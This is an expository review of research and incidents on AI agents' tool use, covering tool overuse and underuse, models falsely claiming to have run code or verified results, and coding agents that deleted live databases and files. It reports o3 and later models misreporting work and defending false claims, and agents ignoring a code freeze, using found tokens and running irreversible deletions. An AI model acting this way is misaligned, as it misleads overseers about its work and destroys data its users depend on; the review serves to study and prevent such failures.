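In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (April 2026), Zeng, You and colleagues argue that models misjudge the limits of their own knowledge. They had each model answer each maths problem 1,024 times without tools and used the share of correct answers to measure its ability on that problem. They then gave the model a Python interpreter, ran each problem eight more times and counted the calls.

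The number of tool calls models made showed no consistent relation to how often they solved a problem without tools. If they judged their abilities well, they would make fewer calls on problems they solved more often. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem on those it solved without tools more than 90% of the time. Another table in the same paper lists only 0.56 calls per easy problem, so the exact rate is uncertain.

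Access to the tool often lowered accuracy on easy problems. On grade-school problems that each model solved at least half the time without the tool, access to it reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 95.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 98.0% to 86.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the drop may be a selection effect, because choosing problems that a model did well on without the tool favours its score without the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly, but only 360 of the 1,319 grade-school problems counted as easy for it, which suggests a fault in the prompting or scoring.

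Some of Zeng and colleagues' own results don't fit the claim that models underestimate themselves. On problems that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Pro solved less than 20% of the time, the models often made no tool call. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models wrongly believed they had found the answer, which would mean that they overestimated themselves on the hardest problems.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

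Sun and colleagues say that models accurately estimate whether they need a tool, while Zeng and colleagues say that these estimates are inaccurate. The two groups measured different things. Zeng and colleagues inferred a model's estimate from how often it calls a tool, but a model that ignored an accurate estimate would make the same calls.

Sun and colleagues also asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools, then chose the opening sentence based on its answer instead of the probe. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 90.4% when they used the probe. The model's stated judgement was therefore useful, but worse than the probe's estimate from its activations. Both accounts could be right, because a model may contain good information about its abilities and still describe them, or act on them, badly.

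Neither paper reports a direct test, which would use one set of problems to compare the probe's prediction and the model's stated chance of success with the model's actual score over 1,024 attempts. If only the probe were accurate, the main problem would be that the model fails to use information it has. If neither were accurate, the model would probably lack that information.

### Training in which calls are free

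A model could also overuse tools without misjudging anything. Zeng and colleagues' second explanation concerns reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. They show that a call is worth making when

```
P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / R) × extra cost
```

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is how heavily the training penalises cost. If λ is zero, even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies a call. As Qwen2.5-7B trained in this way, its calls on competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical account of training agents, describes the same pattern with search, where models made many nearly identical queries without answering more accurately.

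Training can also teach a model to call a tool in response to an irrelevant detail in the prompt. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and put a meaningless tag such as `Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]` on every factual question. When they later put that tag on grade-school maths problems, the search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a reward for correct answers would do little to discourage the unnecessary searches. With a different tag, the effect nearly vanished when 70% or fewer of the tagged training examples were factual questions. They trained only one model, once per condition, so the exact numbers may not hold for other models or training runs.

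### Making calls cost something

Zeng and colleagues tested a remedy for each of the two causes they proposed. For the first, they trained models to prefer whichever of two correct solutions to the same problem used fewer tool calls. Calls fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and 82.8% for ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use Python, and both became slightly more accurate.

For the second, they gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and deducted 0.05 points per call from correct answers only. If a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem unaided, one call improves its expected score only if it raises that chance above 92.3%. If the unaided chance is 20%, the call only has to raise it above 20.5%. The penalty therefore discourages calls mainly on easy problems. For the 7B model, average calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 and average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. For a 32B model, calls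 fell from 2.8 to 1.1 and accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, adjust the penalty to difficulty explicitly. During training, the model makes 16 attempts at each question, at least two of them without tools. A correct answer that uses more calls than necessary loses part of its reward, but the loss is smaller on questions that most attempts get wrong:

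```
reward = accuracy × [d + (1 − d) × efficiency]
```

Here *d* is the share of attempts that failed, and efficiency falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of extra calls grows. A correct answer with an efficiency of 0.5 earns a reward of 0.56 if 14 of the 16 attempts succeeded and 0.94 if only two did.

A Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way averaged 2.08 tool calls on questions requiring search, compared with 2.87 after standard training, and its answers were more accurate. The method also changed how the model learned from individual tokens, so the penalty may not explain the gain in accuracy. The model still overused tools on grade-school maths, making about one call per problem, although the original model solved 90.2% of these problems without a tool.

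Penalising calls can improve accuracy. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows more calls for more complex tasks before applying a penalty. Removing this part of the reward lowered results by about nine points across three benchmarks. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalises extra searches only on questions the model can answer from memory.

Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary, and deducted 0.5 points if it wasn't. Searches on the tagged maths problems nearly disappeared. But they reported results with this penalty only for maths, where search was never needed, so we can't tell whether the model still searched when it should. The judge's instructions also classed double-checking as unnecessary. An agent trained under the same rule in a shell might learn to skip the tests that catch its mistakes.

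### When models make too few calls

The main risk of penalising calls is that models will use tools too little. When Sun and colleagues raised their probe's threshold to 0.9, Qwen3-1.7B made 293 calls instead of 2,709, and its accuracy fell from 88.2% to 47.9%.

Some models already make too few calls. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that needed a lookup and 250 that didn't. The lookups returned values that differed from what a model might remember, such as an altered share price, so an answer from memory would usually be wrong. Seventeen of the models called a tool on at most 1.6% of the questions that didn't need one, but skipped it on 12% to 29% of those that did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 skipped 15.6% and GPT-5.4 Mini skipped 14.2%.

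The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, called tools on 98% and 78% of the questions that needed none. Qwen2.5-72B is about the same size as the larger Llama but made no unnecessary calls, so overuse doesn't depend on size alone. Soni's prompt told the models when to use a tool and when to answer directly, which probably explains why most of them overused tools so much less than in When2Tool.

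Encouraging more calls helps only if the model can use the tool properly. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes agents that operated a computer through its screen and rarely used the other tools available. Rewarding the agents for using tools made them call tools much more often, but they solved no more of the 48 test tasks. Nearly all the calls ran without an error, yet none of 23 find-and-replace calls made the right change.

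A tool call can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one if the model accepts the result too readily. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 abandoned 33% to 40% of their correct unaided answers when an unreliable search returned a different answer. The test had only 90 questions and ran each condition once, so some answers may have changed by chance.

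### Extra calls by models of late 2026

The most recent models have been tested on a related problem, wasted calls within tasks that do need tools. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, gave 27 models 191 tasks, such as checking expense claims against receipts. People solved each task independently and listed the facts and intermediate results that could support an answer. A call counted as useful if it was the first to produce one of these items or if it prepared for such a call.

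| Model | Routine tasks solved | Calls per routine task | Useful calls, routine tasks | Useful calls, strategy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 14.7 | 81.8% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.8% | 17.8 | 75.6% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.8% | 21.1 | 66.1% | 54.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 32.9 | 50.7% | 33.9% |

In routine tasks, the agent follows given rules, while in strategy tasks it must work out a hidden pattern or compare explanations. Newer models often needed fewer calls than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 made 23.8 calls per routine task, of which 64.6% were useful. Opus 5.5 made fewer calls, and a larger share of them were useful. These shares cover only successful runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved nearly as many routine tasks as GPT-6 Astra but made more than twice as many calls.

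Some of the remaining calls still served a purpose. These rules give no credit for confirming a fact with a second tool, even if the first reading came from a blurred receipt, and they may give none for exploration that rules out a wrong explanation. This may partly explain why all 27 models had a lower useful share on strategy tasks.

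## Calls to tools that are missing, and reports of work never done

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. This is a form of tool hallucination, which means calling a tool that doesn't exist or doesn't fit the task, or reporting the result of a call the model never made.

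Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues searched more than a thousand conversations that people and automated agents held with o3, looking for false claims (*Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model*). In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. o3 gave a number and said it had generated and tested it with Python, but the number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 said it had made a copying mistake. In another, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's other reasoning models also falsely claimed to have run code more often than its GPT models did.

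The team suggested several causes. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't do something. A model trained with a Python tool may also keep writing as if it had the tool when it doesn't. And o3 didn't keep its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had found an answer, it had to make up a plausible account. This last cause could explain why o3 defended its claims, but not why it made them.

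Halstead and Westover found similar behaviour in o3-mini, a smaller model. When they insisted that it carry out a long algorithm exactly as written, it sometimes claimed to have done so, and its reasoning showed that it knew it hadn't. They suggest this may result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before answering, but also propose other explanations.

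### What OpenAI reported about o3 and later models

In its system card for o3, a report on safety tests, OpenAI notes that the model made more claims about people than its predecessor o1, and so got more right and more wrong. OpenAI gives no firm explanation.

OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5 system card (August 2025) that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. To reduce this in GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI trained it on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware that the model didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool, made it return error codes, or removed an image the user was asking about.

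| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with a broken tool | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These tests closely resemble the training, so the improvement would probably be smaller elsewhere. On AbstentionBench, an outside test that includes unanswerable questions, GPT-5 Thinking declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3.

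False reports were less common in ordinary use. OpenAI used a monitor to check the models' reasoning in conversations representative of real traffic, and it flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's as deceptive. These figures include minor cases and deception unrelated to tools. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports a similar drop on a related measure, covert deceptive actions, from 5.12% for o3 to 2.46% for GPT-5 across 24 test environments.

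A real call can be misleading too. GPT-5.1 Thinking sometimes used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, and OpenAI tested for this in its checks of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the behaviour didn't appear in simulated ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also misreported completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But during internal use at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had only assigned the expected answer.

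A monitor that reads only the model's reasoning can miss false claims that work is complete. In tests with unreliable tools, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes recognised that a tool was unavailable and planned to say so, but then presented unverified work as complete in its final answer.

The newest of these cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort. Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was missing, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention that the tool was missing. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to produce false reports and left out the standard instructions that discourage them, so both models should do better in normal use. Some of Astra's advantage may come from recognising tests. In simulated coding sessions, Astra showed awareness in its reasoning that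 it was being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

### Testing whether a model declines to call

Before Transluce's report, developers were already testing whether models decline to call a tool. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which began in 2024, includes requests for which none of the offered functions is relevant, so the model should make no call. When2Call, a 2025 benchmark from Nvidia, also tests whether a model asks for missing information or admits that its tools can't answer the question.

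In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model to reason makes tool hallucination more common. They used GPT-4o to write two requests for each of 349 tools, then removed any requests that a model could partly answer from memory. This left 296 tools for two tests.

In the first test, the prompt includes no tools, but the user names one. Asked to use `get_restaurant_address` to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used it and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA. In the second test, the user describes a task and the prompt includes one irrelevant tool. When a user wanted to send a vehicle along a different highway, the model called the only tool it had, which updates the vehicle's sensor calibration.

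DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses, counting one as a hallucination if the model called a tool, claimed the missing tool existed, answered without it, or tried to create one. Yin and colleagues checked some of these judgements by hand and agreed with the vast majority.

The resulting rates combine errors with different consequences. Most harnesses would catch and reject a call to a nonexistent tool. A harness would not catch an invented restaurant address, because it arrives as ordinary text. Calling the calibration tool could be worse, since the tool would run and might change the vehicle's settings.

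### Training a model to reason before calling

In their most controlled comparison, Yin and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on synthetic tasks that required tools, using the same training data, reward and settings. One version called tools directly, and the other had to write out its reasoning first.

| Model | Hallucinations, no tool offered | Hallucinations, irrelevant tool offered | Reward on tool tasks |
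|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the large difference mainly to the reasoning step. But the reasoning version also learned the tool tasks much better, which might have made it more inclined to call tools. If hallucinations rose in proportion to reward, the direct version's hallucination rate in the first test would have been about 60% at a reward of 0.45. That is well below 90.2%, so unequal learning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Yin and colleagues saved copies of the reasoning model during training, so they could test this further by comparing the direct version with an earlier copy that had earned a similar reward.

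The training tasks came with the tools needed to solve them, so neither version practised declining to call a tool. This could explain why hallucinations rose in both, but not why they rose so much more in the reasoning version. Reasoning may give a model more opportunity to justify a poor choice. In the highway example, the reasoning model wrote that updating the sensor calibration might help it choose the best route.

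A general decline in following instructions doesn't explain the rise, because the reasoning model's score on IFEval, a test of simple instructions, fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%. Its score on the Berkeley leaderboard's test of tool calls over several turns rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so the model became better at using available tools even as it became worse at declining to use unavailable ones.

Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school maths problems without tools. Its maths improved, but its hallucination rates rose in both tests, so the rise can occur without practice with tools. The experiment didn't include a matching model trained without reasoning, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning.

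To look for a cause inside the model, the researchers compared its activations before and after the maths training. Activations on maths problems barely changed, while those on tool requests changed considerably, especially in the early and middle layers. This fits the idea that learning to reason about maths disrupts how a model handles tools. The same explanation doesn't work for the tool training, which changed activations on both kinds of input by similar amounts.

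### Models with thinking on and off

The effect was often much smaller in other models. Some Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that can be turned on or off, so Yin and colleagues could compare the same model with and without reasoning. For the others in this table, they compared an ordinary version with a separately trained reasoning version.

| Model | No tool offered, without → with reasoning | Irrelevant tool offered, without → with reasoning |
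|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off or on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off or on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, two versions | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, two versions | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, two versions | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

With 296 requests per test, the increase from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B means 16 hallucinations instead of 12, which could easily be chance. But the rate rose in every comparison, including two with smaller models not listed here, so chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern.

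The size of the effect is harder to judge. When given an irrelevant tool, Qwen3-8B made inappropriate calls far more often with thinking on than off, but Qwen3-32B changed little. The prompt in that test explained in detail how to call a tool but never mentioned that the model could decline. A prompt that did might have produced fewer inappropriate calls.

The largest increases came from small models, while Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, rarely invented a tool even in its reasoning version. Astra's results also show that a strong reasoning model can become much better at reporting that a tool is missing. But OpenAI didn't compare Astra with and without reasoning, so its tests don't show whether reasoning still makes the problem worse in newer models.

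### Prompts and preference training

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to reason first. One was to tell the model not to use any tool that the prompt didn't provide. This reduced the hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5% when there was no tool, and from 100% to 98.9% when there was an irrelevant one. The scoring may partly explain why the rates stayed so high, because a model that obeyed the instruction but answered from memory would still fail.

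Preference training was more effective. Using pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the researchers trained the model to admit when a tool was missing rather than invent a result. They also trained it to call the tool when it was available rather than refuse, so that it wouldn't simply learn to avoid tools. The hallucination rate fell to 55.8% in the first test and 71.4% in the second. But the reward on tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34, which cancelled nearly half of the gain from the earlier training.

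Two remedies tested on one small model are not enough to show that reducing hallucinations unavoidably makes a model less useful, as Yin and colleagues conclude. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking makes far fewer false reports than o3 and is more capable in other areas. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how the honesty training alone affected capability.

### Checking tool names and learning from errors

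In *ToolRLA*, Liu (2026) reduced an agent's calls to nonexistent tools without making the agent less useful. The agent, built on Qwen3-14B, helps financial advisers and has 20 tools for tasks such as looking up a client's investments.

Liu combined three defences. The prompt lists every valid tool and its schema at each step. Before running a call, the harness checks the tool's name against this list, and if the name isn't there, it returns an error like this:

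```json
{"error": "unknown_tool", "valid_tools": ["GetClientOverview", "..."]}
```

The model can then correct the name and continue. To teach this, Liu included examples in about 5% of the 4,200 training trajectories. In these examples, the model calls a nonexistent tool, reads the error and chooses the right tool.

Calls to nonexistent tools fell from about 8% to under 1% after reinforcement learning, in which any run with an invented tool name received no credit for correctness. The model had already learned from the recovery examples when the 8% was measured. Liu doesn't report how much each defence contributed, and this other part of the training may account for much of the drop. Over the same stage, the share of tasks completed rose from 68% to 88%.

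Invented names still appeared in 18 of the 200 failures that Liu examined. The final agent completed 91% of its test queries, which suggests that about 0.8% of all queries failed with an invented name. Wrong argument values were a much more common cause, at 39% of the 200 failures. All these results come from one company's private test, which other developers can't repeat.

Constrained decoding could prevent invented tool names, as it prevented the invented fields in Pi's edit calls. But a model that has started a call and can write only valid names may choose a real tool that doesn't fit. Checking names wouldn't have stopped the call to the calibration tool, because that tool was on the list.

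None of these checks would have caught o3's claim about the prime number, because o3 never sent a call for the harness to check. The harness can compare the model's final message with the trajectory to catch such claims, including the false evidence that agents often gave late in failed terminal runs. If the model in the shop example reported that all five tests pass, the harness could look for a successful test run after the last edit.

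## Agents that deleted databases and files

A deleted database may be gone for good, unlike a false report, which people can correct once they notice it. In five accidents between July 2025 and September 2026, coding agents made calls that ran as written and destroyed data their users needed. In a sixth case, involving a Swedish television series, the first reports blamed an agent, but the broadcaster later denied it.

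### A code freeze that existed only in words

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs web applications. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his approval. Fortune (2025), relying on Lemkin's social media posts, reported that the agent changed the live system anyway and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

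When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. It may have taken the empty results for a fault it had to repair, but a model's later account of its motives is weak evidence. OpenAI's o3, for example, gave plausible explanations for calculations it had never run. The accident does show that the agent could write to the live database and that the freeze was only an instruction, not enforced by permissions.

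The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state, but the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

### Backups stored with the data

In early 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a new website (Nolan 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

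Once Claude had the state file, it ran a destroy operation before setting things up properly, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. It apparently treated everything listed in the file as safe to rebuild. But the file also listed Grigorev's existing site, DataTalks.Club, so the command deleted both sites, a database with two and a half years of records, and the snapshots he was counting on as backups. Amazon, which hosted the data, helped restore it within about a day. Grigorev then planned regular tests of restoring the database and added protections against deletion in Terraform and in his Amazon permissions.

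PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its backups in a similar way that April. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, describes the incident in detail. The company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, the agent found credentials that didn't match. It chose to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway.

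The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway's API this request:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held the live database. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume. Checking would have taken a call or two. Similar unchecked assumptions caused many of the failed terminal runs.

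The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars the next morning, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The agent almost certainly used a Railway API token, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains. Crane and Railway, the two parties with direct knowledge, both describe the credential this way. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, instead writes that the agent used an AWS key, meaning one for Amazon's cloud.

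Crane and Railway disagree about why that token could delete a disk. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the choice wasn't clear when creating a token and that this one had access to the whole account. A narrower token might not have helped, because these types limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention a project token that could only manage domains. If PocketOS needed the token for its live domains, one limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live disk.

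Tom's Hardware reports that Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full. The company keeps separate backups at another site in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. Crane hadn't been able to see any backups because the old API call had removed them from the website's display. Railway's website already let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, and the company extended this to its API. Good Morning America reports that ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Anthropic had not replied to Hughes-Castleberry (2026) when she updated *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

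The 48-hour delay covers deleted volumes, but data can be lost in other ways. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables from inside the database asked for the same recovery, but was told this was a very different case because the volume still existed. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026), another customer, had replaced a volume and learned that the delay doesn't apply if the old one was wiped instead of deleted. According to Railway's *Backups*, daily, weekly and monthly backups are also available, but customers have to turn them on.

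### A live database used as a disposable one

The next accident, in July 2026, involved Prisma, a toolkit that many web developers use to manage databases. When a program needs a new column or table, Prisma records the change in a migration, a file of SQL commands. Running all the migrations in order on an empty database should reproduce the structure of the real one.

Some older Prisma commands do exactly this to work out what the structure should be. They need a second database, called a shadow database, and use it in four steps:

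1. Delete everything in the shadow database.
2. Run every migration in order.
3. Read the resulting tables and columns.
4. Compare them with the structure the developer wants.

Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself. Hosting services often don't allow this, so the developer has to provide an address. If that address belongs to a live database, the first step erases its data without a confirmation prompt.

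A developer had connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, to the live database of a personal website on the hosting service Supabase. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, gives the fullest account. The agent was reworking pages that compared software tools, and it had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure and contents by itself. It ran:

```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url <live database>
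```

The command's name sounds like a harmless comparison, but the agent treated the live database as a temporary one. Prisma emptied it and rebuilt it from outdated migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including the users, their reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't contain them. The agent noticed within minutes, stopped, and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame.

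The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the accident to 28 July. One of the reports it collected dates the accident to early August, which can't be right because Antipov's article appeared on 30 July. All the reports trace back to the developer's own posts.

Prisma replied on the same day as Antipov's article. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames database tools more than agents. Older versions of Prisma suggested `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes the database, when they found a state they couldn't handle. Error messages also named the option that would override a warning, so an agent could get a command to succeed by following the instructions. In another case Madden cites, a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables because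 a settings file pointed to the live database.

Prisma had already tried to protect users from accidents like this. Its *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes a check that detects common coding agents and stops them from running `migrate reset` without explicit permission. On 17 July 2026, eleven days before the accident, Prisma (2026) extended the check to `db push --accept-data-loss`. The agent used neither command, and the check covers only the commands its developers thought to include.

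Prisma 8 removes the reset command and the shadow database. It compares two written versions of the database's structure without connecting to any database, and a migration won't run if the database isn't in the state it was written for. The main limit, which Madden admits even though he is promoting the product, is that an agent with the password can still connect directly and run any SQL.

### A test folder that led to live files

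In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The only evidence is the developer's own account, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer later deleted the post.

The agent was repairing software that analysed historical prices of stock options. It completed most of the jobs, but one was to rebuild a testing environment, and this folder contained junctions. A junction is a Windows link that makes a folder in one place appear in another. An invented layout shows the danger:

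```
C:\project\live\            real files
C:\project\test\data\   ->  C:\project\live\
```

A program that detects the junction deletes only the link, but one that treats it as an ordinary folder deletes the real files and then the link. Python's standard function for deleting a folder and its contents had this bug on Windows until version 3.8.

According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent mistook the junctions for real folders and followed them into the live files. The deletion also damaged the Git database holding the project's history, and the developer had no remote copy. Git normally keeps its history inside the project folder, so it offers little protection against deletion of that folder unless there is a copy elsewhere. The agent reported the damage afterwards, according to Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026).

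A harness has to find where each link leads and check whether that location is inside the folder the agent may change. Checking that the path exists, or that it begins with `C:\project\test`, would not have helped, because the path passes both checks even though the files are somewhere else.

Agents have also deleted the wrong folders when no links were involved. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it. Users of OpenAI's Codex describe similar losses in the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. One had asked the agent to move some cached files to another drive and reported losing 700 GB. Another, who had copies on a separate storage device, published the command, which had nested quotation marks around a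 path with spaces. The shell may have misread where the path ended, though the post doesn't establish this.

### The Swedish television series

On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. Unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server holding the edited programmes and that hundreds of days of work were lost. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it didn't know of any AI involvement. The same day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called the claim disputed.

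*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the series by mistake, a backup had failed, and no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the series again. TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

No published command or log supports either version. TV4 had an interest in protecting its reputation, but human error would have been almost as embarrassing, and its named programme director is a better source than unnamed ones. The case shouldn't count as an agent accident unless better evidence appears. Many readers will have seen only the first story. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) still describes the agent's deletion as fact in its opening paragraph, although the subheading gives TV4's explanation.

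### What each safeguard would have stopped

The table compares safeguards across the five accidents and leaves out the television series. The entries are judgements based on the published accounts, because nobody has rerun the accidents with different settings.

| Safeguard | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Opus 5 and Prisma | Windows junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access that excludes deleting live data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
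| Read-only database role | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Separate test system | Yes | Yes, if Terraform listed it separately | No, it had one | Yes, if the agent had no live address | No, it had one |
| Dry run | Perhaps | Yes, if someone read it | Perhaps | Unlikely | Only if it showed real locations |
| Confirmation prompt | Probably | Probably | Only if it named the live database | Unlikely | Unlikely |

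Narrow access would have worked in every case, but it is the hardest safeguard to set up because someone must know in advance what the agent will need. A read-only role would have protected the Supabase database, but it would also have prevented the agent from repairing it, which was the agent's job. The agent could instead have repaired a copy, and a person or a separate program could then have applied the tested change to the original. Madden describes a planned Prisma service that will test each migration on a copy and back up the real database before changing it.

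A read-only database role would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent deleted the disk that stored the database without ever opening the database itself. It did this through the hosting company, whose token was separate from the database's own accounts. Grigorev's database was exposed in the same way, through Terraform.

A test system protects the live one only if nothing connects the two. The PocketOS agent was working in staging but found a token that worked everywhere, and in the other accident, junctions led out of the test folder. A sandbox that contained neither the token nor the live files would have prevented both accidents. But a sandbox can't stop an agent from deleting data on a remote server if the agent can reach the server and has a valid token for it.

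People also turn off sandboxes that interfere with their work. A user in the *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* thread had given Codex full access because it could create files in the sandbox only by running Python scripts. About 240 GB of files then disappeared.

A dry run lists what a command would do without doing it, so its usefulness depends on what the list includes. Terraform can list everything it is about to destroy, and that list would have included DataTalks.Club. The Prisma accident is a harder case, because the agent was running the kind of comparison that a careful developer might use as a dry run.

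Recent snapshots that the agent couldn't delete would have limited the loss in all five cases, though they wouldn't have prevented the deletions. Crane wants hosting companies to store backups away from the original data, so that one call can't remove both. The failed backup at TV4 shows why someone should also test that backups can be restored.

### The case against asking for permission

Crane criticises Railway for having had no confirmation prompts on its API, but such prompts would probably protect users less than they seem to, because people stop reading them. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, and one request in 5,000 would destroy something important. The user would see such a request about once every 50 working days, after thousands of harmless ones, and would probably approve it out of habit.

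Frequent approval prompts also encourage people to turn them off. In the forum thread *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a user complained that Cursor's list of approved commands was so short that almost everything needed manual confirmation. Even an attentive user may not understand what a command will do; few people would expect `prisma migrate diff` to delete anything.

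An agent can also answer a confirmation prompt that appears in its own shell. Crane therefore asks that any destructive operation be confirmed by a separate route, such as a text message. That would be tiresome for every shell command but reasonable for deleting a live disk, which a company rarely does. In Prisma 8, a confirmation covers only the deletions in the current plan, whereas the older override accepted any loss of data.

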